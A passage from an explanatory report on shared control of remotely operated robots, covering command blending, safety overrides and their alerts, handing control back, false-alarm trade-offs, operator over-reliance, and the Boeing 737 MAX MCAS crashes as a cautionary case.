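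| 4 | Remote operator | Drives the chair while the commands are fresh | The operator works from delayed pictures over a link that can fail |

The order has two weaknesses. The monitor ranks above the occupant, so if the software applies the 50 cm rule literally, it will stop someone who is trying to roll up to a desk. Ranking the occupant above the operator also does little for people who cannot use a joystick. The chair is meant for these people, and they depend on the operator, who ranks last.

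The design is also largely untried. Chandra and colleagues built a small chassis with hobby motors and tested its sensors, but they have only specified most of the fault responses, not implemented them, and have not yet connected the system to a commercial wheelchair.

### Blending two commands

Under shared control, operator and robot both shape the motion at the same time. The usual method is a weighted average, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, write as

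command = (1 − *α*) × operator + *α* × robot.

The operator drives alone when *α* = 0, and the robot drives alone when *α* = 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching control outright is a special case in which *α* jumps between 0 and 1.

The disaster-response controller in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* fixes *α* at 0.5, a value its designers chose by rule of thumb. An equal blend is a poor way to stop a robot. Suppose the operator of the search robot commands 0.5 m/s towards the fallen beam and the robot's own command is zero. The blended command is 0.25 m/s, so the robot still hits the beam. To stop, the robot would have to command 0.5 m/s in reverse, or *α* would have to rise to 1.

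The post that operator and robot try to pass on opposite sides shows how little room a blend leaves. Suppose the post and the robot are each 0.4 m wide. The robot's centre then has to pass at least 0.4 m from the centre of the post. The operator steers to pass 0.5 m to the left, and the robot's planner steers to pass 0.5 m to the right. If left counts as positive, the blended path passes the post at

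(1 − *α*) × 0.5 + *α* × (−0.5) = 0.5 − *α* metres.

With *α* = 0.5 the result is zero, and the robot drives into the middle of the post. With *α* = 0.3 it is 0.2 m left of the middle and still hits the post. The robot collides at every value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the blend is safe only when one side has almost full control.

A safety filter applied after the blending would prevent the collision only by stopping the robot in front of a post, even though either party alone could have driven around it.

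*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) attributes the fault to averaging, which implicitly assumes that operator and robot each have only one possible future path. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) adds that the operator may not choose the planner's preferred route, or even one near it. Trautman's alternative keeps several possible paths for both operator and robot and selects the most probable combination of operator, robot and surroundings.

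As a simplified example, suppose the planner gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, while the operator's stick movement suggests left with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.36 for left and 0.06 for right. The path through the post has zero weight because the robot has detected the post. The robot goes left, which is safe and what the operator wanted.

Trautman reports proofs that this method is optimal and that linear blending is a restrictive special case of it. The proofs depend on a probability model that designers do not know in advance and have to approximate, and the comparisons in the 2016 paper are thought experiments. The criticism of averaging is better supported, because the post example does not need a probability model.

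Designers can also let *α* vary. Dragan and Srinivasa tied it to the robot's confidence about which object a user was reaching for:

*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*),

where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is a fixed range. If *D* is 1 m, confidence is 0.2 at a distance of 0.8 m and 0.8 at 0.2 m. In a "timid" mode, the robot's share rose with confidence up to a ceiling and never became total. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over completely once confidence passed a minimum. The eight participants clearly preferred the timid mode when the robot was heading for the wrong object.

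The same formula would be a bad basis for an override, because the search robot can't learn whether the curtain is solid by getting closer to it.

### How the operator finds out

An operator who does not know about an override may fight it. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, tested this with a real ground robot and 13 people with experience operating robots. While each participant was steering the robot around a target to read the messages on its two sides, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event. The robot then took over and headed back to base.

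The screen showed this in three ways. The battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The participants had practised for this event and knew they should let the robot go. Nine of the 13 kept trying to reach the target, and all nine said afterwards that they had noticed none of the three changes.

Eye tracking supports their account. During the conflict, the nine spent 95 per cent of their viewing time on the video and never looked at the battery icon. The other four each looked at it at least once and let the robot return. The nine's heart rates averaged about 17 beats per minute above resting, compared with about 3 for the other four. The experiment is small, but it shows that a correct message on the screen is not enough, even for trained people.

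All three notices were visual and appeared outside the video picture. A sound would have reached the participants wherever they were looking. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research. One, from US federal regulations, calls for warnings through at least two senses. Another, from a NASA standard, requires a robot to notify its operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations.

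Sound attracts attention but conveys little, so the screen has to explain the override, preferably on top of the video. The most useful explanation includes the measurement behind the decision. If the screen shows "Stopped: object 30 cm ahead, 18 cm high, climbing limit 10 cm", the search robot's operator can see that the motors are working and that pushing harder will not help. If it shows "Stopped: surface 50 cm ahead, detected by laser only" at the curtain, the operator can realise that the laser cannot distinguish cloth from a wall.

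Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine's refusal is pointless unless it comes with reasons, and that a refusal on safety grounds needs a supporting safety analysis. They also want the justification to show why no other decision was possible. That is too much for an operator to read during an emergency stop, so the robot can give a short reason at once and the rest after it has halted.

### Force on the stick, adjusted to the user

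A motorised stick can communicate a hazard through the operator's hand, without any reading. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, use the calculation behind a barrier filter for this purpose. Their software works out the safe command closest to the operator's and pushes on the operator's hand with a force of

*F* = *k* × (safe command − operator's command),

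where *k* sets the overall strength. If the two commands agree, there is no force. The drone still follows the operator's command, so the force is a warning and not an override.

Two settings determine when the push begins and how quickly it grows. One weights the distance from the obstacle, and the other weights the speed of approach. Suitable values are hard to find by hand because small changes can alter the force unexpectedly, and people have different preferences. An operator might want an early, strong push near pedestrians and a weak one near a wall.

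Zhang and Tron therefore let operators teach the system by example. The operator flies once with standard settings while the software records the flight. During a replay, the operator watches the video, feels the recorded forces through the stick, and turns them up or down at a few moments. The software interpolates between these corrections, returning to the original strength where the operator changed nothing. It then adjusts the two settings so that the calculated force matches the desired force as closely as possible.

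On a simulated flight, one pair of settings for all objects reduced the mean squared difference between the actual and desired force by 19.4 per cent, and separate settings for the two most relevant kinds of object reduced it by 23.1 per cent. Both figures come from the recorded moments that the software learned from, so they do not show how well the settings work on a new flight. In a demonstration with a small real drone, the operator requested a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker push near another and none near a third, and the learned settings produced that pattern.

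Neither test measured whether the drone hit fewer things. Letting operators turn off the third obstacle's push is also risky, because an operator who does so while looking straight at the obstacle will get no push on a later flight when it is out of view. Personal settings are reasonable for a warning, but a stop that protects an unaware operator should have limits the operator cannot change.

### Giving control back

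After an override, control can return automatically, at the operator's request, or only after a deliberate reset.

Automatic return is the quickest method, and it suits a barrier filter, which relaxes its limit as soon as the operator turns away from the obstacle. It is riskier after a full stop. Suppose a rescue worker steps in front of the search robot while the operator is holding the stick fully forward. The robot stops, the worker steps aside, and the robot sets off again at full speed with the worker still beside it. A noisy sensor can also make the robot stop and start repeatedly if its reading flickers around the 50 cm limit. Designers can reduce this by having the robot stop at 50 cm and return control only at 70 cm. They can prevent the sudden start by requiring the operator to centre the stick before control returns.

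Chandra and colleagues specify a rule of this kind for a lost link. If no valid message arrives for half a second, the wheelchair goes into neutral, and a second later it brakes. When the link recovers, the chair stays still until the operator opens a new session and releases and re-engages a dead-man control, a switch the operator must hold while driving. The software also discards messages that arrive out of order. Without these checks, an old "forward" command or a hand still on the stick could start the chair with nobody paying attention. The same rule would suit a stop for an obstacle.

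Returning control on request gives the operator time to look around before the robot moves. But it depends on the operator understanding the situation, which they did not before the override. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis of a medical robot, found that several unsafe actions arise at transitions, when the robot's software proceeds as if the person were ready but the person is tired, uncertain or short of information. The handover can fail even when each component works as intended. The analysis supports blocking motion until the person has given the required confirmations, and enforcing a settling period after an interruption.

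A latched stop stays in force until someone resets it. The wheelchair's emergency button works this way and can only be released at the chair. An industrial standard in Mavridou and colleagues' collection similarly allows autonomous operation to resume after a failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. These rules make sense where a person may have a hand in the machinery. But nobody can reach a search robot in a collapsed building, so if its latch could only be released by hand, a stop triggered by a dirty sensor would mean losing the robot.

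The search robot could sensibly ease speed limits automatically, require the operator to centre the stick and confirm after a stop, and use the physical latch only for a button on its body that a rescue worker can press.

### Conflict for control

Even a good rule for returning control fails if the robot immediately takes it back, a problem that Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) call conflict for control in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*. In their experiment, 12 volunteers searched offices with a real robot that could either drive itself or follow the operator's commands. Only the operator could switch modes in one condition, while in another, software could also switch them when it calculated that the robot was making poor progress along its planned route.

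When only the operator could switch control, there were about 9 switches per run. When the software could switch it too, there were about 15, of which the software started only 3.4. The operators therefore made about 11.7 switches themselves, 2.6 more than when they alone could switch. This fits the explanation by Chiou and colleagues that operators were taking back control they had not wanted to give up.

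The software responded to poor progress rather than hazards, but a robot that overrides for safety would be just as likely to make the same mistakes. Some operators drove closer to a warning sign to read it, and others manoeuvred slowly past a box that was missing from the map. The software classified both as poor driving. After each switch, it could not intervene again for a couple of seconds, but the operators' manoeuvres took longer than that, so the conflict resumed.

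When the robot stops at the curtain and the operator cancels the stop, the software could detect the same surface and stop the robot again with every push of the stick. The software should record that the operator has approved contact with this surface, and stop the robot again only if it obtains new evidence, such as a person appearing behind the cloth.

Chiou and colleagues recommend software that infers the operator's goal, explains why it is taking over, and negotiates. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could decline a handover, but the software could insist in a critical situation. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a module for settling disputes about the level of autonomy. Because negotiation takes time, it is more useful after a stop than in the last half second before a collision.

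Some conflicts come from a lasting difference in judgement. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of teleoperated ground robots, propose measuring how closely operator and robot agree on which ground is passable. One of their measures is

1 − |*τ*<sub>h</sub> − *τ*<sub>r</sub>| / Δ*τ*,

with a minimum of zero, where *τ*<sub>h</sub> and *τ*<sub>r</sub> are the human's and the robot's thresholds and Δ*τ* is the range used for comparison. If the robot refuses steps higher than 10 cm, the operator would try steps up to 15 cm, and the range is 20 cm, the agreement is 0.75. The two will clash over every step between 10 and 15 cm. The measure cannot reveal whose threshold is right, but a team can find out by testing the robot on a 12 cm step before the mission.

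Another problem is that the operator may not know who is in control. In the experiment by Dehais and colleagues, moving the joystick gave the participant control, and releasing it returned control to the robot, which resumed its journey to base. Participants who missed the notices had no explanation for why the robot turned away whenever they released the joystick. The word "Supervised" flashed only twice. A permanent label on the video, such as "Robot driving: returning to base", would have shown them who was in control at any time.

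### Who has the last word

The strongest reason to let an operator insist on a command is that the robot can make mistakes it cannot detect. Trautman gives the example of a robot in a hallway where a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the signal that a lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and sends the robot straight towards the service lift beyond. A safeguard that ignores unsafe commands rejects this one and takes the robot to the edge of the hallway, where it gets caught between the pedestrians and the lift. The same safeguard would have been right to reject the command if the operator had been distracted and missed a low obstacle.

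*Want responsible robotics?* (2009), an Ohio State University news release, quotes the researcher David Woods, who proposed a set of laws for responsible robotics with Robin Murphy. Woods says that a robot should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. A robot should therefore protect itself and also be able to transfer control smoothly to the right person. Slavkovik and colleagues similarly call it irresponsible to deny people the last word in every situation. Operators also seem to value having the last word. In a trial by Guler and colleagues, participants accepted the robot's help if it put safety first and left them in control.

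One argument for a stop that nobody can cancel remotely is that the operator may still be unable to see the hazard. Someone who drove at the beam because it was below the camera's view may press "continue" for the same reason. A determined operator can repeat a command without knowing about the hazard. An operator can also overreact. Trautman describes an inattentive driver who suddenly looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel, in which case the car should ignore the driver.

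Remote cancellation also makes every stop depend on the security of the link. The wheelchair prototype's control channel does not check who sends commands, which Chandra and colleagues accept only on an isolated network. If the operator could cancel the wheelchair's stops, an intruder on that channel could too. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that people who can overrule a machine may protect themselves at the expense of others.

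Most of this disagreement depends on whether the operator is informed, and the stop-and-ask dialogue of collaborative control can inform them. An operator who approves contact with the curtain after seeing the camera image and the measurement has at least as much information as the robot. The robot can then carry out the order slowly and with limited force, so that it can stop again if there is a wall behind the curtain.

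This answer does not work for a stop triggered by a person at the scene. A rescue worker who presses the button on the robot may have an arm under its track, and the operator cannot be sure from any camera view that the arm is clear. Only someone beside the robot should be able to release that stop. A stop triggered by a sensor reading is weaker evidence of a hazard, so an informed operator should be able to cancel it. If a bystander may be there, a second person or sensor should first confirm that the way is clear.

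Mavridou and colleagues treat human override as the final layer of control when automatic safeguards fail, but the experts they interviewed said a robot must sometimes temporarily override a person, especially under time pressure.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot stopped on a rail crossing is in danger, so the assumption so far that a stopped robot is safe does not always hold. Suppose a remotely driven car halts across the tracks because its lidar has detected a plastic bag, and a train 600 m away is approaching at 30 m/s, so it will arrive in 20 seconds. If the operator takes 6 seconds to read the reason for the stop, check the picture and cancel the stop, and the car needs 4 seconds to clear the tracks, it escapes with 10 seconds to spare. If someone has to reset the car by hand, it will not clear the tracks before the train arrives.

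If the link has failed, the operator cannot use the right to insist, so the car needs authority to drive off the tracks by itself, forwards if the way is clear and backwards if a person is standing in front. A monitor that can only stop the car does not have that authority. The wheelchair would be at particular risk because its monitor can override both the occupant and the operator. At its intended top speed of 2 km/h, it takes 18 seconds to cover 10 m even without stopping. The best protection is to refuse to enter the crossing until there is clear space on the far side.

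In a fire, the search robot might stop at the curtain while flames spread along the corridor behind it. Only the robot is at risk if it drives on, so an informed operator should be able to cancel the stop. If the link fails, the robot could be destroyed while waiting for instructions. It could instead retreat the way it came, slowly enough to stop for any rescue workers following it. But the route may have changed, and soot may have covered the laser scanner's window. In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, a scanner with a film over its window returned about a quarter fewer usable readings of the area ahead than an uncovered one, although the scenes were not identical. The robot should therefore retreat only when staying put is riskier.

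A drone with several rotors can stop and hover, but an aeroplane that loses too much speed falls, which is why the fighter jets' system pulls up instead of braking. A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. If it has 6 minutes of power left and needs 4 to fly home, it can wait no more than 2 minutes for its operator's decision, and less if it keeps a reserve. After that it has to return or land on clear ground. Cutting the motors should be a last resort because the drone could fall on someone. The screen should show the time left to decide as soon as the hover begins. Otherwise the drone will turn for home for no apparent reason, and its operator may steer it back towards the target until the battery is empty.

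## False alarms, missed hazards and reliance on the robot

Even an accurate detector produces mostly unneeded overrides if hazards are rare. Suppose that 1 in 200 moments of the search robot's drive holds a real hazard, and that its detector catches 99 per cent of hazards but also fires in 1 per cent of safe moments. In 20,000 moments, the detector catches 99 of the 100 hazards and also fires in 199 of the 19,900 safe moments. Only 99 of its 298 overrides, or 33 per cent, are warranted.

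In general, if a fraction *b* of moments holds a hazard, and the detector fires in a fraction *h* of hazardous moments and *f* of safe ones, the warranted share is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The share of overrides that are warranted depends heavily on how common hazards are where the robot is working. With the same detector, 84 per cent of overrides are warranted in dense rubble, where 1 moment in 20 holds a hazard, but only 5 per cent are in a nearly clear building, where 1 moment in 2,000 does. A team that tests its robot on an obstacle course will therefore get a much better impression of the detector than an operator who drives the robot down ordinary corridors.

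Overrides can be justified even when this share is low. With the costs used earlier for a routine mission, a stop is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 6 per cent likely to be real. But this threshold depends on the cost of each stop staying the same, and an operator who has sat through 199 needless stops may respond badly to the next one.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, such as the number of laser points in the robot's path, and the software overrides the operator when the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold reduces unneeded overrides but causes the software to miss more hazards. The table shows this trade-off for the same 20,000 moments. The scores for safe and hazardous moments are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to reproduce the figures of 99 and 1 per cent.

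| Safe moments in which the detector fires | Unneeded overrides | Missed hazards | Share of overrides warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 995 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1% | 199 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 6 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 18 | 98% |

With the losses assumed for routine missions, the 0.1 per cent setting gives the lowest total loss of the four. If each override causes ten times as much loss because a survivor is waiting, the 0.01 per cent setting gives the lowest total. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. Reducing both requires a better detector or a second source of information.

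*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with two settings of a simulated mine detector. The first setting gave false alarms in 6 of 50 trials without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines. The second gave 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. Both were right in 83 per cent of trials. Because half the trials contained a mine, 87 per cent of the alarms were correct at the first setting and 79 per cent at the second. If only 1 trial in 200 had contained a mine, about 3 and 2 per cent of the alarms would have been correct. Experiments with so many real hazards may therefore underestimate how much operators come to distrust a detector in the field.

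### Why sensors misread a scene

The calculations so far treat errors as if they were scattered at random. In practice, they cluster around particular materials and conditions.

| Cause | Effect on the reading | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and smoke | Particles scatter laser light back, so a cloud can register as a solid surface. Thick smoke also hides what is behind it. | Either |
| Glass | Most of the laser light passes through, so the scanner measures the wall beyond. | Missed hazard |
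| Reflections from mirrors, polished metal or water | The light bounces away, so the scanner measures nothing or places an object where there is none. | Either |
| Tall grass | Soft stems register as an obstacle and hide rocks or ditches. | Either |
| Holes and descending stairs | A level laser beam passes over the edge. | Missed hazard |
| Poor calibration | A tilted or shifted sensor puts every object in the wrong place. | Either |

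A detector that catches 99 per cent of hazards overall may still miss nearly every glass door. It may also stop the robot needlessly dozens of times in one dusty room and then work perfectly for an hour.

A small calibration error can make the robot detect a hazard too late to stop. If its laser sits 15 cm above the floor and a knock tilts it up by 5 degrees, the laser passes over an 18 cm high beam until the beam is 34 cm away. At 0.5 m/s the robot can still stop in time, but at 1 m/s it needs 60 cm to stop and hits the beam.

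### Checking one sensor against another

Suppose the robot has two detectors, each with the original error rates of 1 per cent, and stops only when both fire. If their errors are independent, both fire in 0.01 per cent of safe moments (0.01 × 0.01), and together they catch 98 per cent of hazards (0.99 × 0.99). In 20,000 moments, the robot makes 2 unneeded overrides and misses 2 hazards. A single detector with a threshold strict enough to limit unneeded overrides to 2 misses 18 hazards.

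Most of this benefit disappears if the errors have a common cause. If half of each detector's false alarms come from dust clouds that set off both, the robot makes about 100 unneeded overrides, and only half of its overrides are warranted. A second laser scanner is therefore a poor check on the first in dust. Radar is a better second sensor because it passes through dust and smoke more easily than laser light does. Sonar can detect glass, which laser light passes through.

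Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. For example, the robot could slow when either detector fires and stop when both do. If the detectors' errors were independent, only 1 hazard in 10,000 would get no response, but the robot would slow down needlessly in about 2 per cent of safe moments.

### Operators who stop heeding the robot

Safety engineers often set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most of the resulting alarms are false, and that people who experience many false alarms respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

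An operator can ignore an alarm, but a stop takes effect whether or not the operator believes it. An operator who distrusts the stops responds afterwards, by cancelling them without looking or switching the protection off. Suppose that, after 199 needless stops, an operator cancels 20 per cent of stops blindly. Of the 99 hazards the detector catches, the robot is protected from only 79. With the stricter 0.1 per cent setting, the detector catches 94 hazards. If the operator cancels only 2 per cent of those stops blindly, the robot is protected from 92. In this example, the stricter setting protects the robot better even though it catches fewer hazards. Concern about such distrust led the designers of the fighter-aircraft system to rank avoiding interference above preventing crashes.

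Measurements of the effect come mostly from aircraft and cars, and they conflict. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, pilots complied less as false alerts became more common. Even so, a system with four false alerts for every miss improved their accuracy, and the study concluded that missed alerts were harmful. The 0.1 per cent setting has a similar ratio, with 20 false alarms to 6 misses, but the 1 per cent setting has 199 false alarms for every miss, far outside the range this result supports. A false stop also does more harm than a false alert.

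Accuracy alone does not determine whether people respond to warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were highly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In one of these studies, false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

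There is less evidence from teleoperation, but it suggests that people object most to help that works against their intentions. In the office-search experiment by Chiou and colleagues, operators took back control that the software had taken from them. In the trial by Guler and colleagues, one group of participants preferred no assistance and the other preferred assistance with a strict safety barrier. Participants gave the other forms of assistance mixed ratings and reported less control when the help differed from what they intended. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), some users kept driving with the arrow keys, which were familiar and worked well enough.

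One remedy is to intervene less when the operator has probably noticed the obstacle. In *Attentiveness Map Estimation for Haptic Teleoperation of Mobile Robot Obstacle Avoidance*, Zhong and Hauser (2022) used the visual prominence of obstacles and a model of working memory to estimate which ones an operator was aware of. Their software reduced the control stick's resistance for those obstacles, so that the operator could approach one on purpose. In simulation, this improved task performance, safety and user experience compared with resistance that ignored awareness. However, the software may wrongly estimate that the operator has noticed an obstacle, and so weaken the resistance when it is needed.

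### Operators who expect the robot to save them

A robot that is nearly always right causes the opposite problem, because its operator may monitor it too little. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Reliance becomes complacency when people monitor a system too little and performance fails as a result. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people detected more of the automation's failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working without automation.

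The study of the caregivers' robot found a similar pattern in teleoperation. Users seemed to grow more confident in the automation as they used it, and some relied on it too much without recognising its limits. But patience with a robot can also come from experience rather than complacency. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once in each run. Novices intervened earlier than the others. People with more experience of robots gave the robot time to solve the problem itself, so they intervened closer to the point where it was truly stuck. Only five participants were highly experienced, and the study cannot show whether the same patience would be harmful with a robot that had missed a hole.

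The evidence from vehicles includes more serious consequences. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises 103 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Some knowingly bypassed the check that their hands were on the wheel, and others used the software in unsafe places because they did not understand its limits. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Cessna 208B Grand Caravan PK-FSL, Monday 18 June 2018* reports that Indonesian investigators named the pilot's reliance on the ground-proximity warning as a contributing factor in the accident, in which the light aircraft continued to descend in cloud.

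The harm from over-reliance depends on what the robot cannot detect. Suppose an operator misses 10 per cent of hazards when driving without protection, but 50 per cent once they trust the robot to stop. If the robot catches 99 per cent of the hazards its sensors can detect, and its errors are independent of the operator's, both miss only 0.5 per cent of those hazards, compared with 10 per cent without the robot. For hazards the sensors cannot detect, such as holes, the miss rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent. With these figures, the robot makes the drive more dangerous overall if more than about 19 per cent of hazards are undetectable. Designers can reduce the danger by showing on the screen what the sensors do not cover and by including undetectable hazards in operator training.

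### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst known consequences of letting software act on false data occurred in airliners with pilots on board. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings.

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which changed its handling near a stall. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. The US aviation regulator,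 the FAA (2022), says MCAS was meant to give the control column the feel that regulations require. When the angle reading was false, MCAS overrode the pilots unnecessarily.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016 and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. An earlier version on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and activated only once, and its pilots could cancel it by pulling back on the stick.

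Boeing staff had raised relevant concerns about MCAS before the crashes. One engineer asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect it. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was counteracting his attempts to trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. Participants in a review meeting then considered false sensor readings and decided that no redesign was needed. One engineer had written that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty, but it kept operating in both crashes.

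A replacement sensor on one of Lion Air's aircraft read about 20 degrees too high because a repair had left it miscalibrated. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), MCAS pushed the nose down several times on the flight before the crash. That crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. They reported some of the warnings after landing. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the procedure the crew had used, so the next crew did not know about either.

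On 29 October 2018, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, but using the trim switches reset MCAS, and because the false reading persisted, it activated again about 5 seconds after they finished. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each command, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

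The FAA then ordered a revised procedure that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than its partner. After two MCAS commands, the crew apparently used the switches, but disconnecting MCAS did not undo the nose-down trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the flight data recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

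Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the other effects of a false sensor reading. The crews in the accidents had to find the cause while the control column shook and several warnings were active. The manuals and training also lacked guidance on MCAS. The Indonesian investigators also listed weaknesses in the Lion Air crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication.

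### Lessons for a robot that can stop

The redesign of MCAS dealt with each of these faults separately, and most of the changes have a counterpart on a ground robot.

| Fault in the original system | Change to the aircraft | Counterpart on the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate it | The software compares both sensors and rejects readings more than 5.5 degrees apart | Confirm an obstacle with a different kind of sensor before steering away |
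| It acted again after each correction by the pilots | It activates once for each period of high angle of attack | Do not repeat an override the operator has cancelled without new evidence |
| Repeated commands added up | A limit preserves enough control through the column alone | Limit the total distance the robot may move without the operator |
| Safety depended on a quick response | Safe flight no longer depends on how quickly the crew acts | Make a mistaken override harmless until a slow operator notices it |
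| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only with an optional indicator | The alert is standard on every aircraft | Always show sensor disagreement on the screen |
| A repair left a sensor miscalibrated | Technicians make an independent final check | Measure a known object before each mission |

According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, pilots can override the new version at any time, which corresponds to a remote operator's right to insist on a command.

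Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the aircraft's software now switches MCAS off when the sensors disagree, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. This response does not suit every robot. If the search robot's laser detects a beam and its sonar does not, switching off the protection would let an operator who is unaware of the beam keep driving towards it. The robot should slow down or stop and show the operator both readings. It should switch off only its automatic steering, since a wrong turn could create a new hazard.

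The most important difference is that a ground robot can usually stop and wait, while an airliner has to keep flying as its crew look for the fault. If a dusty laser stopped the search robot 20 times and the operator needed 15 seconds to clear each stop, the robot would lose five minutes. A survivor could die because of that delay, but the robot would still be intact and under control. A robot that backs away from obstacles is more like the 737 MAX, because its mistaken movements add up. If it reversed 30 cm from each of 20 phantom obstacles, it would travel 6 m in a direction nobody chose, possibly into a hole or a rescue worker.

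## What experiments show about safety and mission success

A search robot that returns undamaged may still have failed its mission if needless stops delayed it by five minutes. No single number measures both safety and mission success, so whether overrides appear to help depends partly on what the experimenters measured.

### Why the measures can disagree

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
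|---|---|---|
| Collisions | How often the robot hits something | A brush against a wall counts as much as a crash |
| Clearance | The smallest gap between the robot and an obstacle | Passing close on purpose looks like a near miss |
| Completion | The share of runs that reach the goal | It depends on the time limit and on how much damage the rules allow |
| Time | How long a run takes | It often covers only the runs that succeeded |
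| Workload | How demanding the operator finds the job | An operator who has not noticed a danger may feel relaxed |
| Sense of control | How much influence the operator feels | A high rating is compatible with dangerous driving |

Most of the studies below measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

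One measure can improve while another gets worse. A robot that slows down near obstacles prevents collisions by giving its operator more time to react, but it takes longer to complete the run. A robot that halts whenever anything comes within a metre keeps a wide clearance but can't get through a door. A robot that steers itself leaves the operator with less to do but also less control over where it goes.

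Mission success means completing the task within the mission's limits of time and damage, so the same override can raise the success rate of one mission and lower that of another. Suppose that, without an automatic stop, 20 of 100 search robots are wrecked and the other 80 reach a survivor within 12 minutes. With the stop, only 4 are wrecked, but needless halts delay 30 of the remaining 96 beyond 12 minutes. The stop raises the success rate from 80 to 96 per cent if the survivor can wait an hour, but lowers it to 66 per cent if the survivor has air for only 12 minutes.

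### A house with invisible obstacles

*A shared control approach for obstacle avoidance in robot supported USAR* (Dudzińska and Herskind, 2021), a master's thesis from Aalborg University in Denmark, comes closest to testing an operator who is unaware of a hazard. Participants operated a simulated urban search and rescue (USAR) robot in a partly collapsed house. Their screen showed a floor plan with the walls and the robot's position, but no camera picture. Obstacles blocked all but one route to each goal. The robot's laser detected them, but the screen did not show them. Participants had to reach a yellow, a red and a blue circle, in that order, as fast as they could.

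Each participant drew one of three arrangements by lot:

- **Sound warnings.** From 0.8 m away, the participant heard beeps that came faster as the robot approached the obstacle, and from the left or right headphone according to its position. The participant did all the driving.
- **Robot steering.** From 0.4 m away, the robot turned itself to follow the side of the obstacle, while the participant controlled only its movement forwards and backwards.
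- **Full takeover.** From 0.4 m away, the robot both turned and drove, at 0.1 m/s.

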